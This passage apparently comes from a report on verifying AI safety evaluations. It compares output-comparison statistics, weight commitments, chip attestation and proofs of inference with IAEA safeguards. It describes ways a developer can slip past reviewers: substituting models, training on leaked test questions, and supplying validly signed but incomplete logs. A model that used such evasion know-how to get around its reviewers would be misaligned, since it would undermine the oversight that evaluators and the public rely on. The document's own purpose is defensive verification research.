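The operator has legitimate secrets, such as the details of its process. The inspector must be able to trust the readings, and the operator must be sure that the equipment and the inspectors do not take away more information than it agreed to reveal. The guide suggests keeping sensitive drawings on the site, in an area the operator controls but under IAEA seals, and it warns that measures to protect secrets should not create "blind spots". The IAEA does not share its readings until the operator has declared how much material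 it has, because every measurement contains some error and an operator who saw the readings first could fit the declaration to them.

### Comparing outputs

An AI reviewer who has tested a model through an API will want to know whether customers get the same model, with the same settings and safeguards. Comparing outputs is the one check that a reviewer can make without the developer's help, provided the model is on sale. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a statistical test of whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. A simplified version has four steps:

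1. The reviewer picks a prompt with several reasonable answers, such as a request to name a colour, and sends it 100 times to the version under examination. Suppose 60 of the replies are "blue".
2. The reviewer sends the same prompt 100 times to the public service, and 42 of the replies are "blue".
3. A program mixes the 200 replies, deals them at random into two piles of 100, and records the difference in the number of "blue" replies. It repeats this thousands of times to find out how large a difference chance alone produces.
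4. A difference of 18 or more appears in fewer than 2% of the random deals. If the reviewer had set the limit at 5% beforehand, the conclusion is that the two services differ.

With a limit of 5%, one in 20 comparisons of identical services will give a false alarm. A reviewer who made 20 such comparisons would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so they would need a stricter limit.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure, because a test that would catch a full substitution can miss a partial one. If the original model answers "blue" 60% of the time and the substitute 20%, about 25 replies from each side would usually be enough to notice that the public service was sending every request to the substitute. If it sent only 10% of requests there, the share of "blue" replies would fall to 56%, and the reviewer would need about 2,400 replies from each side for an 80% chance of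 detecting the change. Tests that use many prompts and whole replies are better, but they also need far more data when the substitution is partial.

Telling clearly different models apart is fairly easy. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a tool, LLMmap, that distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy using eight prompts. However, it also reports the conclusion of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that software-only tests do not reliably detect subtle model substitutions.

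The main practical obstacle is that honest companies serve the same model differently. They may store its weights with less precision to save memory, or run it with other software, which slightly changes its replies. According to *KBF* (2026), which compares auditing methods, one earlier test told the two providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs that offered the same model. Another study found that in 10 of 34 such pairs, the two services differed more than services running different models.

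*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed to tolerate legitimate variation. It used 143,955 replies, including some from 26 honest services that offered one of two open-weight models and some from six substitute models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every honest service. When a tenth of the replies came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Rival methods that had to accept the same legitimate variation had no power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests. These are good results for a method that uses only text, but a regulator could hardly penalise or clear a company on the basis of one such test.

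Tests of this kind are more useful for finding services that deserve a closer look than for certifying them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. On one of these services, the outputs sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from those of the official models on two benchmarks. The paper warns that passing the test would not certify that a service supplies the model it claims to, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

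A safety reviewer's interests also differ somewhat from a customer's. If a company stores the weights at lower precision after the review, a customer might consider an alarm about the change a nuisance, since the model is nominally the same, but the reviewer could have good reason to repeat the most important safety tests. *Referential Security* makes a similar point about models whose configuration drifts while the name stays the same.

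Reviewers could monitor such drift cheaply after an examination ends. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more next words are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model noticeably changes the answers. The method performed about as well as tests that use the model's word probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. Its prompts must be chosen for each service and may need replacing after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for all services and accumulates evidence over time, which is simpler for a regulator monitoring many models.

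Output comparison can show, with a known rate of false alarms, whether replies to the prompts tested differed during the test period, but not why. It is of little use for a model that the developer uses only internally, because there is no public service to compare it with. It is also of little use for the version without safeguards that reviewers sometimes receive, because that version should behave differently from the public one.

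### Fingerprints of the weights

With the developer's cooperation, a reviewer can identify a model much more precisely. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single number in the file changes the string completely. If a developer publishes the hash of a model's weights before a review, anyone who later holds the file can recompute the hash and check that the weights haven't changed. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, so the developer can publish it without revealing the model.

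A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but not that a server is running either of them, and a reviewer who cannot open the file has to trust the developer's calculation of the hash. Proof systems therefore build on a more elaborate fingerprint, called a commitment, which lets the developer prove facts about the weights later without revealing them. Commitments take longer to compute than hashes. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how a developer trained a model, committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters for models of up to 13 billion parameters, or roughly half an hour for the largest. The developer has to do this only once for each version of the model.

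### Attestation by the chip

Hardware attestation ties the fingerprint to a running machine. Some processors can measure the software they load and sign a report of it with a key that the manufacturer built in. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, such a report can show that nobody has altered the code, that the expected model is loaded, and that both are running in an encrypted environment. If the report covers the safety filters and settings as well as the weights, the reviewer can check those too.

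The reviewer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and how it manages its keys. According to the workshop summary, these systems usually give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which matters when the inspected company keeps the machines in its own building. The IAEA uses sealed enclosures to address that problem, and the workshop also discussed enclosures for AI hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that attestation depends on particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

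Size is another limit, because the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes. Two terabytes would fill about 20 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each. According to the May 2026 workshop summary, current systems were typically not practical for running models that large. Attestation may therefore be ready sooner for a small safety filter than for the large model it is used with.

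### Proofs of correct computation

A verifier can check a cryptographic proof without trusting the chip. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model, translates every step of the calculation into equations, and produces a proof that the equations hold. Checking the proof takes much less work than running the model. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such a system, FlashProve, and mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use.

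Until recently these proofs were far too slow for language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a faster system that runs on a single graphics processor, and compares it with FlashProve. Song proposes proving only random samples of the calculation.

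| System | Largest model | Measured cost | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 388 seconds for a 7-billion model | One run, with some steps approximated |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 41 to 50 times the ordinary computation | A whole reply, including random word choices and where it stops |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 71 to 93 times the ordinary processing time | By default, the most likely next token after a given text |
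| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion with 153 samples | 450 seconds | Random samples of the calculation and of the generated tokens |

The times come from different machines and workloads, so they are only roughly comparable. Trade press reports, such as Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), put FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

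Sable and FlashProve both prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Ordinary servers use rounded decimals, and their results can change slightly with the order in which a chip adds numbers, so there is no single correct answer to prove. The whole-number version is a slightly different model. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, predicted the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For FlashProve's model, the figure was between 90% and 94%. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, Sable's versions of two newer models scored within two points of the originals. But a safety review of the ordinary model would not automatically apply to the whole-number version, and the proofs would not mean much unless the developer served that version to customers.

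Song's design avoids this by checking the calculation the server actually performed, within a tolerance for rounding, but its guarantee is looser. At the default setting, a valid proof shows that less than half of the computation, and less than half of the generated tokens, broke the rules. Lowering that threshold from a half to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work.

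The systems also differ in how well they protect the model's weights. FlashProve hides them, while each Sable proof leaks a little information. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so for now Sable suits open-weight models. Its proofs are also large, about 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, though one processor core can check a proof of that size in 19 seconds.

Proving everything in a long agent test would be expensive. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt. At Solberg's price, proving an attempt of that length in pieces would cost about $500, and proving 300 would cost $150,000. A frontier model would probably cost much more. The reviewer could make the cost manageable by checking a random sample. The developer would first commit to all its replies, and the reviewer would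 then choose 50 at random for proof, much as an IAEA inspector secures the results before choosing samples. If a tenth of the replies had come from another model, the sample would have about a 0.5% chance of missing all of them.

The lightweight method, which its paper compared with zkLLM, also relies on selection. The company commits to a record of the whole calculation, a step that took 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along a chosen path through the network. This is thousands of times faster than a full proof, but each check covers a tiny part of the calculation and reveals some of the weights.

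### What a valid proof leaves open

A full proof such as Sable's shows that a committed model produces a particular reply to a given prompt. Song notes that this establishes possession of a valid record of the calculation, not which machine did the work or when. The reviewer must separately establish that the commitment belongs to the right model. If the developer publishes a commitment for the version under review and proves its customers' replies against that same commitment, the replies match the reviewed version. Otherwise, the proofs may be valid but apply to a model that nobody reviewed.

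Safeguards need separate checks because they are often separate programs. Song's commitment includes hidden instructions, number formats and the rule for choosing words, but the first version leaves out external classifiers, which many safety filters use. These would need their own commitments and proofs. A reviewer who received proofs only for the main model would know what that model had written but not whether the filter was on.

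None of these methods shows that the developer supplied all the relevant replies. A signature proves which program wrote a log, but if the program started a day late, the log can be valid and still lack the first day. METR and Redwood had a similar problem at OpenAI, where the first transcripts were apparently genuine but most of the relevant ones were missing. Proofs would have confirmed that the transcripts were real without revealing the gap. An inspector at a nuclear plant can compare signed readings with a count of the containers in the store, and an AI reviewer needs some equivalent to that count, such as total computing time.

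### Hiding the reviewer's questions

Developers want to keep a model's weights and design secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that reviewers need secrecy as well. They define a privacy problem as one side needing information that the other wants to keep private, and a mutual privacy problem as this happening in both directions. They think many outside evaluations have a mutual privacy problem. The reviewer wants to know how the developer trained the model, while the developer wants to be sure that the reviewer stays within the agreed limits and keeps the model secure. The obvious way for the developer to check is to watch the reviewer.

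If the developer sees the test questions, those questions may end up in its next model's training data, even by accident. A high score would then reflect training on those questions. A developer that knows the scoring method can also raise the score without improving the quality the test is meant to measure. Questions about weapons or hacking may also contain dangerous information.

Reviewers who use company-hosted tools have difficulty keeping their test questions secret because the model has to read them. A reviewer can encrypt a prompt sent to the developer's server, but the server must ordinarily decrypt it before the model can answer, and whoever runs the server can keep a copy. Some developers promise to retain nothing, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that a reviewer may have no way to verify this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, let OpenAI's o3 take only a "semi-private"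 set of questions and kept the fully private set off the company's servers. Questions might also be stored on company laptops or in company test harnesses.

Attestation could help by showing that a server runs only software that does not store prompts. Anthropic has described confidential inference, a system in which only servers verified as trustworthy can decrypt data. It designed this to protect customers' data and its own weights, but test questions would need much the same protection. The usual zero-knowledge proofs don't solve the problem, because they hide the developer's weights from the reviewer but still let the developer see the prompt. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote, they knew of no cryptographic method that could guarantee that an API's operator was not logging its use.

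An early demonstration kept both sides' secrets in a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that neither side can look into. It could run only benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the reviewer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also recommends enclaves, combined with legal agreements and controls on the premises. Alternatively, a neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs. This would require no new technology, but both sides would have to accept the same intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control.

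Secrecy can lower the quality of a test. Anthropic said after an early evaluation by METR, then called ARC, that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Outsiders also find it harder to criticise a test they cannot see. Bucknall and colleagues reply that accreditation could assure the public of an evaluator's quality, and that evaluators could get much of the benefit of collaboration if developers gave them more access and information.

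A reviewer could also split the questions at random. Suppose the reviewer has 200 questions, lets the developer see half of them and use them to suggest improvements, and keeps the other half secret. If the developer's next model scores 80% on the shared half and 60% on the secret half, the gap is very unlikely to be chance and suggests that seeing the questions helped. The reviewer can fully trust this comparison only once, because running the secret half on the developer's servers exposes it too.
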